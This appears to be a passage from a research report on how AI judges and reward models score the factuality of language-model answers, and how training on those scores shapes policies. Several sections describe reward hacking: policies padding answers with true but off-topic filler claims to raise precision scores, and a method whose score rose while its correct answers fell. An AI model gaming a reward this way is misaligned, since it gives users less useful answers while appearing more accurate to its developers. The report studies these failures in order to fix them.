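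Instead of accepting or rejecting each answer, the judge could output the probability $c$ that it is right, and the developer could use $(c-t)/(1-t)$ as the reward. Suppose the judge has learned nothing about the Boardwalk but has learned that the policy gets 30% of such questions right. It outputs 0.3 for every answer, so the reward is always −1.8, which is the average reward a guess would get if graded against the true answers. The policy learns to abstain, even though the judge can't distinguish the answer "Oasis" from the answer "The Smiths".

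This advantage doesn't depend on giving the judge more facts, but it does require the judge's probabilities to be calibrated for the policy and the kind of question. For example, about 30% of the answers to which it gives a probability of 0.3 should be right. A judge that reported 0.8 for these answers because the policy gets 80% of all questions right would reward guessing again. The right probabilities also change as training changes the policy, so developers would have to keep checking the judge's probabilities against answers they can verify.

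Some evidence suggests that language models contain information about how likely an answer is to be correct. Kalai and colleagues reproduce results from OpenAI showing that GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions were well calibrated after its initial training on text, though less so after reinforcement learning. Training a reward model changes the model further by fitting its probabilities to labellers' choices. A reward model can therefore predict very accurately that people will prefer the confident answer without indicating whether that answer is true.

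Fein and colleagues provide evidence from reward models themselves. They compared a model's internal states for hedged and plain versions of the same answers, and took the difference between the two averages as a direction $p$, scaled to length 1. They then removed that direction from each internal state $h$:

$$h_{\text{null}} = h - (p^\top h)\,p$$

The final score is a linear function of the internal state, so this removes the part of the score that depends on $p$ without retraining the model. The bias against hedging fell in all five models, and their accuracy on RewardBench 2 didn't drop significantly.

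After the change, the models scored direct wording higher on questions where they had ranked the plain answers correctly, and hedged wording higher where they had ranked them incorrectly. They seem to have had some information about their own reliability, which their general bias against hedging had hidden. This signal might only reflect how hard the questions were, but it would still be useful for deciding when a policy should hedge. The experiment doesn't show that the signal is accurate enough to use as a probability in a scoring rule.

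Leng and colleagues took pairs of chosen and rejected responses, added high and low confidence scores to both, and fine-tuned a reward model to prefer high confidence on the chosen response and low confidence on the rejected one. Afterwards, the model preferred low confidence on rejected responses and ranked the original responses about as well as before. Policies trained with it also stated their confidence more accurately.

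That result is encouraging, but the model was learning to judge the policy's stated confidence rather than report its own. The researchers also selected training pairs in which the chosen and rejected responses had clearly different scores. A reward model can learn from such pairs that bad answers should come with low confidence, yet still be unable to identify the bad answer when the two differ only in the name of a band.

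Evidence from Jev, a newer judge, is less favourable, because its confidence didn't help identify its apparent errors on factuality. A judge that has learned the same falsehood as the policy would also report a high probability for the false answer. Reported uncertainty is most useful when the judge hasn't learned a fact and reports low confidence. A developer can then let the policy abstain or pay for a person or a tool to look up the answer.

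## Giving the judge references, documents and search

A judge that hasn't learned a fact can still grade a claim about it by comparing the claim with a reference answer, a document or a search result. In *No Free Labels*, correct reference answers helped the judges even on questions the judges had answered incorrectly.

References exist only for questions that somebody has already answered. For other prompts, the system has to find evidence first, and each step can fail. Suppose it picks out a false claim 90% of the time, finds a page that settles it 80% of the time, and reads that page correctly 95% of the time. It then catches 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.95, or 68%, of false claims. That would be much better than the 30% or so that GPT-4o seemed able to rule out without a reference on questions it had got wrong, but nearly a third would still depend on what the judge already knows.

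### Checking a response claim by claim

Long responses contain many claims, so systems that check them usually split them up first. Take this response to the question about the Boardwalk:

"Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk in Manchester in August 1991. Noel Gallagher played guitar that night. It must have been quite an evening."

The second sentence is false, because Noel Gallagher hadn't joined the band yet and was in the audience. A claim checker would work like this:

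1. Extract the atomic claims, which are single checkable statements. There are four here: Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk, the Boardwalk was in Manchester, the gig was in August 1991, and Noel Gallagher played guitar at it. The last sentence is an opinion.
2. Search for evidence about each claim.
3. Decide whether the evidence supports each claim.
4. Combine the verdicts. Three of the four claims are true, so the score is 75%.

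If the fourth claim is written as "He played guitar that night", the search query contains no name or event. If the checker treats the opinion as a claim, no page will support it and the score drops to 60%. A search might also return a page that calls Noel Gallagher the guitarist of Oasis but doesn't mention this gig. A careless judge would accept that page as support and give the response 100%.

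Even when every verdict is right, the last step can reward off-topic claims. Adding "Manchester is a city in England" and "Liam Gallagher sang for Oasis" would raise the score from 75% to 83% without correcting the mistake. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) calls such true but off-topic statements filler claims. It found them in about two fifths of the long responses from every training method that produces them, and one method's reward increases with the number of filler claims.

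Small errors on single claims also add up when a judge compares whole responses. Suppose a checker accepts 95% of true claims and 15% of false ones, and its errors are independent. It scores two responses with 20 claims each, one entirely true and one with two false claims. The true response scores higher about 79% of the time, the two tie 14% of the time, and the response with false claims scores higher 7% of the time.

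### FActScore, SAFE and VeriScore

Min and colleagues introduced FActScore in 2023 and tested it on biographies, where most of the evidence is on one Wikipedia page. In 2024, Wei and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced SAFE, which searches the web and so can check responses on many more topics. VeriScore, which Song, Kim and Iyyer published later that year, uses a stricter definition of a claim.

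| Tool | Claims it checks | Evidence | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | All atomic claims | The subject's Wikipedia page | Share supported |
| SAFE | Claims relevant to the prompt, rewritten to make sense alone | Google results for several queries that a model writes | F1@K |
| VeriScore | Verifiable claims only, leaving out opinions and advice | Google results for each claim | F1@K |

A response can get a perfect FActScore by making one safe claim. F1@K prevents this by also counting how many supported claims a response contains:

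$$F_1@K = \frac{2PR_K}{P + R_K}, \qquad R_K = \min\left(\frac{S}{K}, 1\right)$$

Here $P$ is the share of checked claims that the evidence supports, $S$ is the number of supported claims, and $K$ is the number of supported claims that counts as enough. If $K$ is 4, the three-sentence Oasis response scores 0.75. Its first claim alone scores 0.40, although FActScore would give that claim 100%. That claim fully answers the question, so a $K$ of 4 is too high for this prompt. VeriScore sets $K$ to the median number of claims in responses to similar prompts.

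Wei and colleagues compared SAFE with crowdworkers on about 16,000 claims, and the two agreed on 72%. The researchers then checked 100 of the disagreements and sided with SAFE on 76. SAFE cost $0.19 per response, compared with $4 for the crowdworkers. These results come from a model that newer ones have replaced, but they show that crowdworkers' labels aren't a reliable standard for claim checkers.

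Asking people to approve a judge's verdicts is an even weaker test. In *To Call or Not to Call* (2026), three annotators reviewed a language model's verdicts on the claims in 100 responses. Two endorsed over 99% of the verdicts and the third endorsed 92.1%. But after correcting for chance, the third annotator barely agreed with the other two about which verdicts were wrong. The paper calls this a limited check. People who see the verdict first may go along with it, so it would be better to have them label the claims before they see it.

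### More passages and smaller claims

*FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) turned claim checking into a reward model. One small language model splits a response into atomic claims. A retriever finds ten Wikipedia passages, a second small model labels each claim true or false, and the reward is the share labelled true.

To choose this design, they compared several versions with human annotations of errors in model responses. They ranked the responses by how many errors each version found and measured how well the ranking matched the human one. Their measure, Kendall's τ, is the share of pairs of responses in the same order minus the share in the opposite order:

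| Model that checks the claims | Unit checked | 5 passages | 10 passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct Llama 7B | Atomic claim | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| Fine-tuned Llama-2 70B | Atomic claim | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Instruct Llama 7B | Whole sentence | 0.20 | 0.25 |

Ignoring ties, the best version put 67% of pairs in the same order as the humans, a modest result for a reward, since random ordering would give 50%. Ten passages worked better than five in every row of the table, but Lin and colleagues didn't test a version without retrieval, so we can't tell from these results how much retrieval adds.

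Checking whole sentences was clearly worse. The first sentence of the Oasis response contains three claims, and a single true-or-false label can't show how many are wrong. The 7B model did slightly better than the 70B one, which fits the idea that comparing texts takes less stored knowledge than recalling facts. However, the two models were also trained differently.

The retriever searches with the user's prompt instead of the claim. For the Boardwalk question, it might find the history of the venue but nothing about who played guitar. Searching for each claim separately would be more precise, but it would take four searches for this short response.

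### RewardAgent

Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reward Modeling*, reduced the number of searches by checking only the points on which two responses differ. Their system, RewardAgent, adds these checks to an ordinary reward model:

1. A language model called the router reads the prompt and decides which checks it needs. It can choose a factuality check, a check of explicit constraints such as a word limit, both or neither.
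2. In the factuality check, a language model finds the main contradictions between the two responses, writes a query for each, gathers evidence and scores both responses. The evidence comes either from Google or from the model's own knowledge.
3. In the constraint check, a language model writes Python code to test each constraint. The score is the average over all the constraints.
4. The system adds these scores to the score from ArmoRM, an 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on preferences.

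As a formula, the final reward is

$$r(x,y) = \lambda\, r_{\mathrm{RM}}(x,y) + \sum_{i \in A_x} w_i\, a_i(x,y)$$

where $A_x$ is the set of checks that the router chose for prompt $x$ and $a_i$ is the score from each check. Peng and colleagues set all the weights to 1. In a plain sum, the score that varies most has the most influence, so the scales matter. The main text describes a factuality score from 0 to 1, but the prompt in the appendix asks the model for a score from 1 to 10. The paper doesn't explain how one becomes the other.

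If one response names Oasis and the other names The Smiths, a single search can settle the contradiction. But if both responses also put the gig in 1993, RewardAgent won't check the date, because they agree on it. This doesn't affect the choice between the two responses, but the winner can still contain false claims. RewardAgent may also miss a false detail that appears in only one response, because the other doesn't contradict it.

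Peng and colleagues tested RewardAgent on the chat part of RM-Bench and the knowledge part of JudgeBench:

| Judge | RM-Bench, same style | RM-Bench, false response more elaborate | JudgeBench, knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM alone | 76.7% | 34.6% | 51.9% |
| GPT-4o mini alone | 60.5% | 15.0% | 51.9% |
| RewardAgent (GPT-4o mini) | 86.0% | 60.2% | 68.2% |
| The same with Google search | 84.2% | 59.7% | 60.7% |
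| RewardAgent (Llama 3 8B) | 79.3% | 53.5% | 52.9% |
| The same with Google search | 76.0% | 49.9% | 55.2% |

RewardAgent did much better than ArmoRM on most of these tests, but search lowered five of its six scores. The largest drop was 7.5 points on JudgeBench, or about 12 of the 154 pairs. Peng and colleagues suggest that the search results contained noise or irrelevant information.

The choice of tests is another likely reason. In RM-Bench, GPT-4o inserted the errors into its own answers, so a similar model may be able to spot them without search. JudgeBench uses exam questions, many of which need reasoning that a web page won't supply. Search should help most with facts that the judge hasn't learned, and neither test selects for those. These results therefore don't show that search is unnecessary for judges.

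Without search, most of the gain came from breaking the task into steps. When Peng and colleagues had GPT-4o mini score each response in one step, accuracy fell from 73.1% to 54.0% on RM-Bench and from 68.2% to 52.9% on JudgeBench. Finding the contradiction first probably helps the model focus on the disputed fact rather than style, so it makes better use of what it has learned.

The router's mistakes also lowered accuracy. Running the factuality check on every pair raised the Llama version from 66.4% to 79.5% on RM-Bench and from 52.9% to 73.1% on JudgeBench. The GPT-4o mini version gained only 3.6 and 1.9 points. Oddly, the Llama version then did better than the GPT-4o mini version on both tests, even though Llama 3 8B is the weaker model. Peng and colleagues don't explain why.

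In best-of-32 sampling on 500 TriviaQA questions, RewardAgent chose correct answers more often than ArmoRM. The researchers also used each system to label preference pairs for training a 7-billion-parameter policy. The policy scored 54.8% on TriviaQA before training, 51.6% after training on ArmoRM's labels and 55.3% after training on labels from the Llama version of RewardAgent. The factuality check therefore mainly prevented a loss of accuracy.

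Later work has trained judges to use tools or weigh evidence. *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains judges to write and run code while judging. Code can count words or redo a calculation, but it can't establish who played at the Boardwalk. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) is closer to fact-checking. It trains a 4-billion-parameter reward model to judge whether evidence from several sources supports an answer, and reports 83.9% accuracy on its own benchmark. Such a model depends on the evidence in its prompt, so it can't take into account a page that refutes the answer if nobody searched for that page.

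Search benchmarks usually test the policy's ability to search, not the judge's. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) explains that the grader in FACTS Search, Gemini 2.0 Flash, only compares the policy's final answer with a reference answer. A model could do very well on this test and still be poor at finding evidence against someone else's claim.

### Judging against a supplied document

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the policy receives documents along with the question and should base its answer on them. The judge can read the same documents, so it has no need to search. Several benchmarks cover this situation:

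- FACTS Grounding gives a policy a long document and a request, and language-model judges decide whether the document fully supports the response. It ranks policies, so it tests judges only indirectly.
- RAG-RewardBench, from 2024, tests whether reward models prefer the better of two responses. It covers reasoning across documents, citations, declining to answer when the documents lack the answer, and documents that conflict.
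- ContextualJudgeBench, from 2025, tests judges on refusals, faithfulness to the document, completeness and conciseness. As in JudgeBench, a judge has to choose correctly in both orders, so guessing gives 25%.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MARCH*, collected ContextualJudgeBench results for many judges and added their own. The refusal columns cover pairs in which one response answers and the other declines:

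| Judge | Refusal, answer in the document | Refusal, answer not in the document | Faithfulness (questions) | Average of all eight parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-70B | 82.4% | 11.2% | 48.0% | 39.6% |
| GPT-4o | 64.0% | 52.0% | 68.0% | 45.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.0% | 52.0% | 72.0% | 51.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.0% | 43.2% | 34.8% | 29.7% |
| MARCH (trained on science questions) | 38.1% | 64.0% | 53.6% | 52.3% |

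Skywork-70B, a judge trained on preferences, did well when the document contained the answer and far worse than guessing when it didn't. It seems to score responses that answer the question higher, whatever the document contains. Giving a judge evidence therefore doesn't remove the bias against "I don't know" that reward models show without evidence.

MARCH trains Llama 3.1 8B to check its own answers by playing three roles. The Solver answers a question using the documents. The Proposer turns that answer into pairs of short questions and answers, such as "When was the gig?" and "August 1992". The Checker answers the same questions from the documents without seeing the Solver's response. If the documents give 1991, the Checker's answer won't match. The reward is 0 if every answer matches and −1 if any differs. Li and colleagues focused on numbers, which models often copy or combine incorrectly.

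They hide the response because a judge that has just read "August 1992" may look for reasons to accept it. Having a judge write its own answer first did harm when it couldn't answer the question, but the Checker can usually find the answer in the documents.

After training, the model's score on FACTS Grounding rose from 57.1% to 85.2%. Li and colleagues chose the version of the model with the highest average on the same tests they report results for, so the scores are somewhat inflated, although selection alone is unlikely to explain a gain of 28 points. They also used their own judge and took a majority verdict over eight responses, which makes comparisons with the public leaderboard unreliable. On ContextualJudgeBench, MARCH's high average comes largely from its conciseness scores. It is still well behind GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 in the faithfulness column above.

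The Checker and the Solver are the same model, so both may misread a table the same way, and the response would still earn the full reward. The all-or-nothing rule also favours responses that make fewer claims. If each claim has a 2% chance of a mismatch, a response with five claims avoids the penalty 90% of the time, while one with 30 claims avoids it only 55% of the time.

### Why groundedness is not enough

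A judge could score perfectly on all these document tests and still be unable to detect false claims about the world. If the document is the fanzine that wrongly names The Smiths, a judge of groundedness should accept "The Smiths" and reject "Oasis". This takes careful reading but no knowledge of music. Most groundedness tests don't include documents that contain errors, so they can't show whether the judge would notice them.

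Groundedness rewards can also penalise true statements. In *Lessons from Training Grounded LLMs with Verifiable Rewards*, Sim, Pala and colleagues (2025) reward a policy for declining to answer when the documents don't contain the answer. If the documents never mention the Boardwalk, a policy that correctly names Oasis from memory gets a lower reward than one that declines. This makes sense for a product meant to give sourced answers, but the reward doesn't measure whether an answer is true.

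In one of Sim and colleagues' results, training improved a model's citations but made its answers less correct. On a set of ambiguous questions, the version of Qwen3-4B that answers without first reasoning fell from 62.5 to 51.3 for correctness. Its citation score rose from about 69.5 to 74.9, a change calculated from the averages they report. A developer who tracked only citations would have missed the drop in correctness. This result was an exception, as overall groundedness improved for most models and correctness often improved with it.

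### Missing and misleading pages

Search can't help if no page covers the fact. Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, built a grader called FactForm that looks for evidence on Wikipedia. For 212 of 998 questions (21%), the passages it found didn't settle the answer. The questions were trivia and common web searches, so the share would probably be higher for obscure facts, which are also the ones a judge is least likely to have learned.

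The system then needs a rule for claims it can't check. FActScore counts unsupported claims as errors, which lowers the score of a response that states an obscure truth. FactForm falls back on the judge's own knowledge but gives an answer only 0.75 points if the judge rates it as true and 0.5 if the judge is unsure.

Sometimes the page exists but the system searches badly. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* describes KnowRL, a training method whose reward looks up Wikipedia pages by title. Ordinary questions don't come with a title, so this part of the reward gives no useful signal for them. *To Call or Not to Call* includes examples in which search made a policy's answers less factual. In one, GPT-OSS-120B got a full factuality score when it described "Sky Blue" without search and a lower score when it used search. Several things share that name, so a search could easily return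 pages about the wrong one.

Pages can also mislead a judge that reads them correctly. FLAME's copy of Wikipedia dates from December 2021, so its reward model would find no support for a true claim about a later event. Imprecise summaries can mislead a judge too. Feng and colleagues' test included a question about which number on the Beaufort scale equates to a gale. The correct answer is 8, but FactForm's summary of the evidence described a gale as spanning forces 8 and 9, and the judge accepted "9".

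### References that leave out correct answers

An accurate reference list can still be incomplete. Feng and colleagues studied this with EVOUNA, a public set of answers from five older systems, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, labeled correct or incorrect using reference lists. They had people research 400 of the answers without seeing the references. They estimated that about 30% of the sampled answers labeled incorrect are factually correct, while only about 4% of those labeled correct are wrong.

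For example, a judge that saw only the references rejected "Columbus" as the largest city in Ohio because the references list Cleveland, which is out of date. It also rejected "Melbourne" as the place Dame Edna Everage comes from when the reference was Moonee Ponds, a suburb of Melbourne. In an earlier sample, Feng and colleagues found 26 correct answers that EVOUNA marks incorrect. Judges with only the references gave these answers average scores of 0.29 to 0.34 out of 1, while judges with retrieved facts gave them 0.65 to 0.78.

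A reward model tested against this key would lose a point for preferring "Columbus" to "Cleveland". SimpleQA reduces this risk by requiring each question to have one indisputable answer, but older question sets have no such rule.

FactForm combines references with search. It writes queries from the question alone and summarises the results in a short note. The judge then accepts an answer that matches a reference, unless it also contains a relevant falsehood. If the answer doesn't match, the judge consults the note, and if the note doesn't settle the matter, it uses its own knowledge. The table shows results on the new answers, with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as the judge throughout. Balanced error is the average of the points lost by correct answers and the points gained by incorrect ones:

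| Grader | Points lost by correct answers | Balanced error |
|---|---|---|
| Correct/incorrect judge, references only | 0.198 | 0.112 |
| Correct/incorrect judge, references and note | 0.184 | 0.095 |
| Five-point judge, references only | 0.161 | 0.116 |
| Five-point judge, references and note | 0.125 | 0.096 |
| FactForm without the note | 0.115 | 0.087 |
| FactForm | 0.082 | 0.077 |

The note helped every grader. Even without the note, FactForm did better than the reference-only judges because its rules let the judge use its own knowledge when an answer doesn't match a reference. But FactForm also gave incorrect answers more credit, an average of 0.073 points compared with 0.027 from the correct/incorrect judge with references only. A developer who mainly wants to avoid rewarding false statements might reasonably prefer the stricter judge.

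FactForm's advantage in balanced error also depends on the judge model. When Feng and colleagues used GPT-6.1 Terra and compared the graders on answers they had all scored, FactForm's balanced error was 0.071, against 0.050 to 0.051 for the reference-only judges, a difference within the margin of error. FactForm was still significantly better at ranking answers. In pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer, it scored the correct one higher 98.2% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 94.9% to 97.0% for the other judges.

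### What checking costs

With two runs of the judge per answer, FactForm cost about $0.0034 and a judge with only the references cost $0.0008. The difference is small for a benchmark but larger in training, where a judge may score many responses to each prompt. Suppose a developer samples 16 responses to each of 10,000 questions and judges each response once. At Feng and colleagues' prices, FactForm would cost about $180 and the reference-only judge about $64. Checking the same 160,000 responses with SAFE at $0.19 each would cost about $30,000. SAFE's price dates from 2024 and covers long responses with many claims, so the comparison is rough, but searching for every claim is clearly much more expensive.

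The design also affects how quickly the policy gets its reward. FactForm searches without using the response, so a developer can prepare the notes before training starts and use each one for all 16 responses. SAFE and VeriScore can't begin searching until the policy has written its claims. But a note prepared in advance covers only the answer to the question. It might confirm that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk but not mention whether Noel Gallagher was on stage.

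## What happens when a policy is trained on a factuality reward

A benchmark tests a reward model on a fixed set of responses. During training, the responses change because every update makes high-scoring ones more common. If a reward model overrates certain false responses, the policy will write more of them, even if it rarely wrote them before.

The training objective from the first section has an exact solution, which shows how far this can go. The policy that maximises the average score minus the KL penalty is

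$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r_{\mathrm{RM}}(x,y)/\lambda}$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Take a policy that answers the Boardwalk question with Oasis 60% of the time, The Smiths 1% of the time and other bands 39% of the time. The reward model gives Oasis 1 point and other bands 0, but a false belief leads it to give The Smiths 3:

| Answer | Before training | λ = 1 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.25 |
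|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oasis | 60% | 73% | 50% | 2% |
| Other bands | 39% | 18% | 4% | 0% |
| The Smiths | 1% | 9% | 46% | 98% |

This reward model is right on 97.5% of pairs of one true and one false answer from the starting policy, because only one false answer in 40 names The Smiths. Training on its scores helps if the penalty is strong, but if the penalty is weak, the policy ends up wrong 98% of the time. Developers usually stop training long before a policy reaches this point, but training pushes the policy in that direction from the first update.

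The opposite mistake costs less. If the reward model gave one true phrasing far too low a score, the policy could simply use another.

### Reward models that overrate unfamiliar claims

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, studied what causes such overestimates. They trained reward models based on Llama 2 7B to score answers to trivia and exam questions as correct (1) or incorrect (0). On subjects familiar to the model, half the training answers were correct. On unfamiliar subjects, they trained one version only on correct answers and another only on incorrect ones. When tested on new questions about unfamiliar subjects, the first version's scores drifted towards 1 and the second's towards 0, whether or not the answers were right.

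This happens because a model can't learn which unfamiliar answers are right if it knows nothing related to them. It can still reduce its training loss by predicting the typical label for such answers, and it then does the same with new unfamiliar answers.

This makes it risky to train a reward model on responses from a stronger language model. Suppose each true claim in a response earns 2 points and each false one loses 3, as in the long-form experiments by Kang and colleagues. Adding a claim then raises the expected score only if the claim has more than a 60% chance of being true. If 80% of the obscure claims in the stronger model's responses are true, a reward model that can't check them will learn to give such claims about +1 each. A weaker policy then gains about a point for every obscure detail it invents. If the training responses come from the weaker policy itself and only 30% of their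 obscure claims are true, the reward model learns to give such claims about −1.5 each, so inventing details lowers the policy's reward.

Kang and colleagues call a reward model of the second kind conservative. They built one by sampling responses from Llama 2 7B, the same model the reward model started from, and labelling them with FActScore. For comparison, they trained a standard reward model on GPT-3.5's responses to the same prompts. They then used each to train a policy with PPO. These are the average shares of true facts in the policies' responses:

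| Task | Before PPO | Standard reward model | Conservative reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 47% | 53% | 64% |
| Book and film plots | 45% | 54% | 80% |

The two trained policies stated about the same number of true facts, so the difference came from false ones. Asked about the film *The Whales of August*, the starting policy invented a town as the setting. The policy trained with the conservative reward model wrote only that two elderly sisters live together in Maine.

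The models are now old, and the comparison has a confound. The policy also started from Llama 2 7B, so the conservative reward model had trained on responses much like the ones it would score. Some of its advantage may come from that similarity rather than from scoring unfamiliar claims conservatively. A conservative reward model will also mark down obscure claims that are true.

### Scores that are too close together

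A reward model can also fail by giving every response nearly the same score. Policy-gradient methods such as PPO learn from differences between the scores of responses that the policy is likely to write. Razin and colleagues measure these differences with the reward variance, which equals half the average squared gap between the scores of two sampled responses:

$$\mathrm{Var}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[r_{\mathrm{RM}}(x,y)\right] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y' \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\left(r_{\mathrm{RM}}(x,y) - r_{\mathrm{RM}}(x,y')\right)^2\right]$$

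They prove a lower bound on the time the policy needs to improve by a given amount. The bound doesn't depend on accuracy and is proportional to the variance to the power −1/3, so cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 raises it tenfold.

To test this, they used the reward model ArmoRM as a stand-in for the true reward and trained a policy with 2.8 billion parameters on several imperfect copies of it. They also made a version that ranked responses exactly as ArmoRM did but with the scores squeezed together:

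| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses |
|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% |
| Trained only on other models' responses | 0.314 | 58.7% |
| ArmoRM itself | 0.256 | 100% |
| ArmoRM with squeezed scores | 0.111 | 100% |

The squeezed version improved the policy more slowly than less accurate reward models did. In the first couple of epochs, even ArmoRM itself did worse than one of its imperfect copies. After one epoch, the gain in true reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and at −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's responses, though these figures come from only a handful of reward models. Accuracy mattered more with longer training, because gains from imperfect reward models levelled off sooner and could reverse.

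High variance isn't enough either. In a second experiment with public reward models, training on the one with the highest variance raised its own scores the most, but it was inaccurate, and the true reward didn't rise with them. The best reward model also differed from one policy to another. In best-of-N sampling, however, a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice, because the method uses only the ranking.

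Razin and colleagues' result clearly applies to a reward model that can't tell true answers from false ones, although they didn't study factual knowledge. The reward model described earlier adds 3 points for an answer it recognises as true and subtracts 0.5 for a hedge. Suppose the policy names Oasis in 30% of its responses and hedges in half of them, independently. If the reward model has learned the fact, the reward variance is 1.95, and 97% of it comes from whether the answer is right. If it hasn't, the variance is 0.06, and all of it comes from hedging. The policy then slowly learns to stop hedging but keeps naming the wrong band as often as before.

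Some algorithms hide the low variance. GRPO (group relative policy optimization) samples a group of responses to each prompt and subtracts the group's average score from each response's score. The usual version then divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Four responses with scores of 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.52 therefore produce the same update as four with scores of 0, 0, 0 and 1. If the judge's small differences are noise, this rescaling makes the policy learn from them as strongly as it would from large, real differences.

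### Precision, detail and relevance

Long responses offer a policy more ways to raise its score without becoming more accurate. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, designed a reward to close off several of them. A fast version of VeriScore counts the claims in a response ($T$) and how many of them web searches support ($F$). The reward is

$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu\,\mathbb{1}(y \succ y_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

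where λ and μ are weights (this λ has nothing to do with the KL penalty). A response that doesn't put its reasoning and its answer in the required format gets −1 instead.

The first term, precision with 1 added to the denominator, penalises invented claims. The extra 1 avoids division by zero and also makes very short answers less attractive. An answer with one true claim and no false ones scores 0.50, while ten true claims score 0.91 and fifty score 0.98. The second term discourages very short answers more directly by rewarding each supported claim, with smaller gains as the number grows.

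The last term discourages irrelevant responses. In an early experiment, a policy asked "Who is Leon Wildes?" wrote that he was an immigration attorney and that it had few details, then listed facts about immigration law. With this term, a response earns the bonus μ only if a language model judges it better than a reference model's response.

Chen and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with several versions of the reward and averaged the results over six sets of prompts. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred a response to the original model's:

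| Training | λ | μ | Precision | Supported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, more weight on detail | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

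The policy with the best precision and a high claim count had the lowest win rate. Chen and colleagues looked at its responses and found that it had added general statements that were true but less relevant. A developer who tracked only factuality would have chosen this policy.

The main model's reward uses precision and relevance but not the detail term. The model still states 23% more supported claims than the original model, which the extra 1 in the denominator may partly explain. An offline alternative, trained on pairs of responses collected in advance, reached almost the same precision (67.8%) but a win rate of only 37.8%.

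These are large gains, but VeriScore supplied both the training reward and the final scores. Chen and colleagues used different language models for the two, which rules out some kinds of overfitting. The policy could still have learned to write claims that VeriScore tends to accept, and nobody checked the results by hand.

### When filler pays

The relevance bonus is at most 0.1, so a policy can still gain by adding enough true but irrelevant claims. A response with 8 supported claims out of 10 scores 8/11, or 0.73, on the precision term. Adding ten true filler claims raises this to 18/21, or 0.86. Even if the filler makes the response lose the entire relevance bonus, the total rises from 0.83 to 0.86.

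How much filler pays depends on the response it is added to:

| Supported claims before filler | Precision term | After ten filler claims | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 10 | 0.18 | 0.57 | 0.39 |
| 8 of 10 | 0.73 | 0.86 | 0.13 |
| 29 of 40 | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.06 |

The last row is close to the average response from Chen and colleagues' main model. The gain in that row is smaller than the bonus, which helps explain why a weight of only 0.1 worked in their experiment. In the first row, the bonus is far too small to offset the gain. A policy therefore gains the most by writing about something else when it knows little about the subject it was given, as happened with Leon Wildes.

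*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* reports similar cases from a policy trained without the relevance term. When asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, the policy said that it had no information about him, then explained what garden designers do and named three others. The precision term gave this response 0.93. A response that stopped after the honest admission would have received almost no reward.

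### Rerunning five methods

The same study is the first independent attempt to reproduce five methods of training for factuality. It covers Chen and colleagues' method, which it calls FactGRPO, along with FLAME, FAITH, KnowRL and FactAlign. (FactAlign labels whole responses and single sentences as desirable or undesirable.) The researchers first reran each method in something close to its original set-up:

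| Method | Published result | Result of the rerun |
|---|---|---|
| FLAME | 5.6 points more factual than standard training on biographies; 51.2% win rate | 2.6 points more factual; 37.7% win rate |
| FactAlign | Gain of 24.8 points | Gain of 2.7 points for the released model, loss of 2.6 for a retrained one |
| KnowRL | SimpleQA score rises from 1.9% to 4.6% | Rises from 2.0% to 5.7% for the released model |
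| FactGRPO | Precision on biographies rises from 25.9% to 47.1% | Rises from 35.8% to 36.9% |
| FAITH (without its retrieval stage) | Gain of 1.2 points | Gain of 0.3 points |

None of the methods reproduced in full, but some of these failures are more informative than others. The FactAlign retraining used a small model and left out part of the training data, and its loss is in the same direction as the result of the original paper's own test without that data. The FactGRPO rerun had only 400 training steps, 11% of the original number, and updated a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. The researchers predicted that it would fall far short.

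KnowRL's result reproduced, but it is the least reassuring of the five. Its score leaves out questions that the model declines to answer. On 500 SimpleQA questions, the starting model answered 449 and got 9 right. The trained model answered 35 and got 2 right, yet its score was nearly three times as high.

The researchers then trained all five methods on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and tested them on the same questions. To see how much the grader mattered, they graded the short answers twice, with GPT-4o and with the open model gpt-oss-120b. The table gives the share of questions answered correctly, and the share declined according to GPT-4o:

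| Policy | SimpleQA, GPT-4o | SimpleQA, gpt-oss | SimpleQA, declined | TruthfulQA, GPT-4o | TruthfulQA, gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 3.4% | 3.0% | 81.2% | 41.6% | 46.6% |
| FLAME | 3.2% | 3.0% | 85.1% | 42.4% | 47.1% |
| FactAlign | 3.2% | 2.9% | 81.3% | 43.5% | 46.9% |
| KnowRL | 3.2% | 3.1% | 82.2% | 40.3% | 45.9% |
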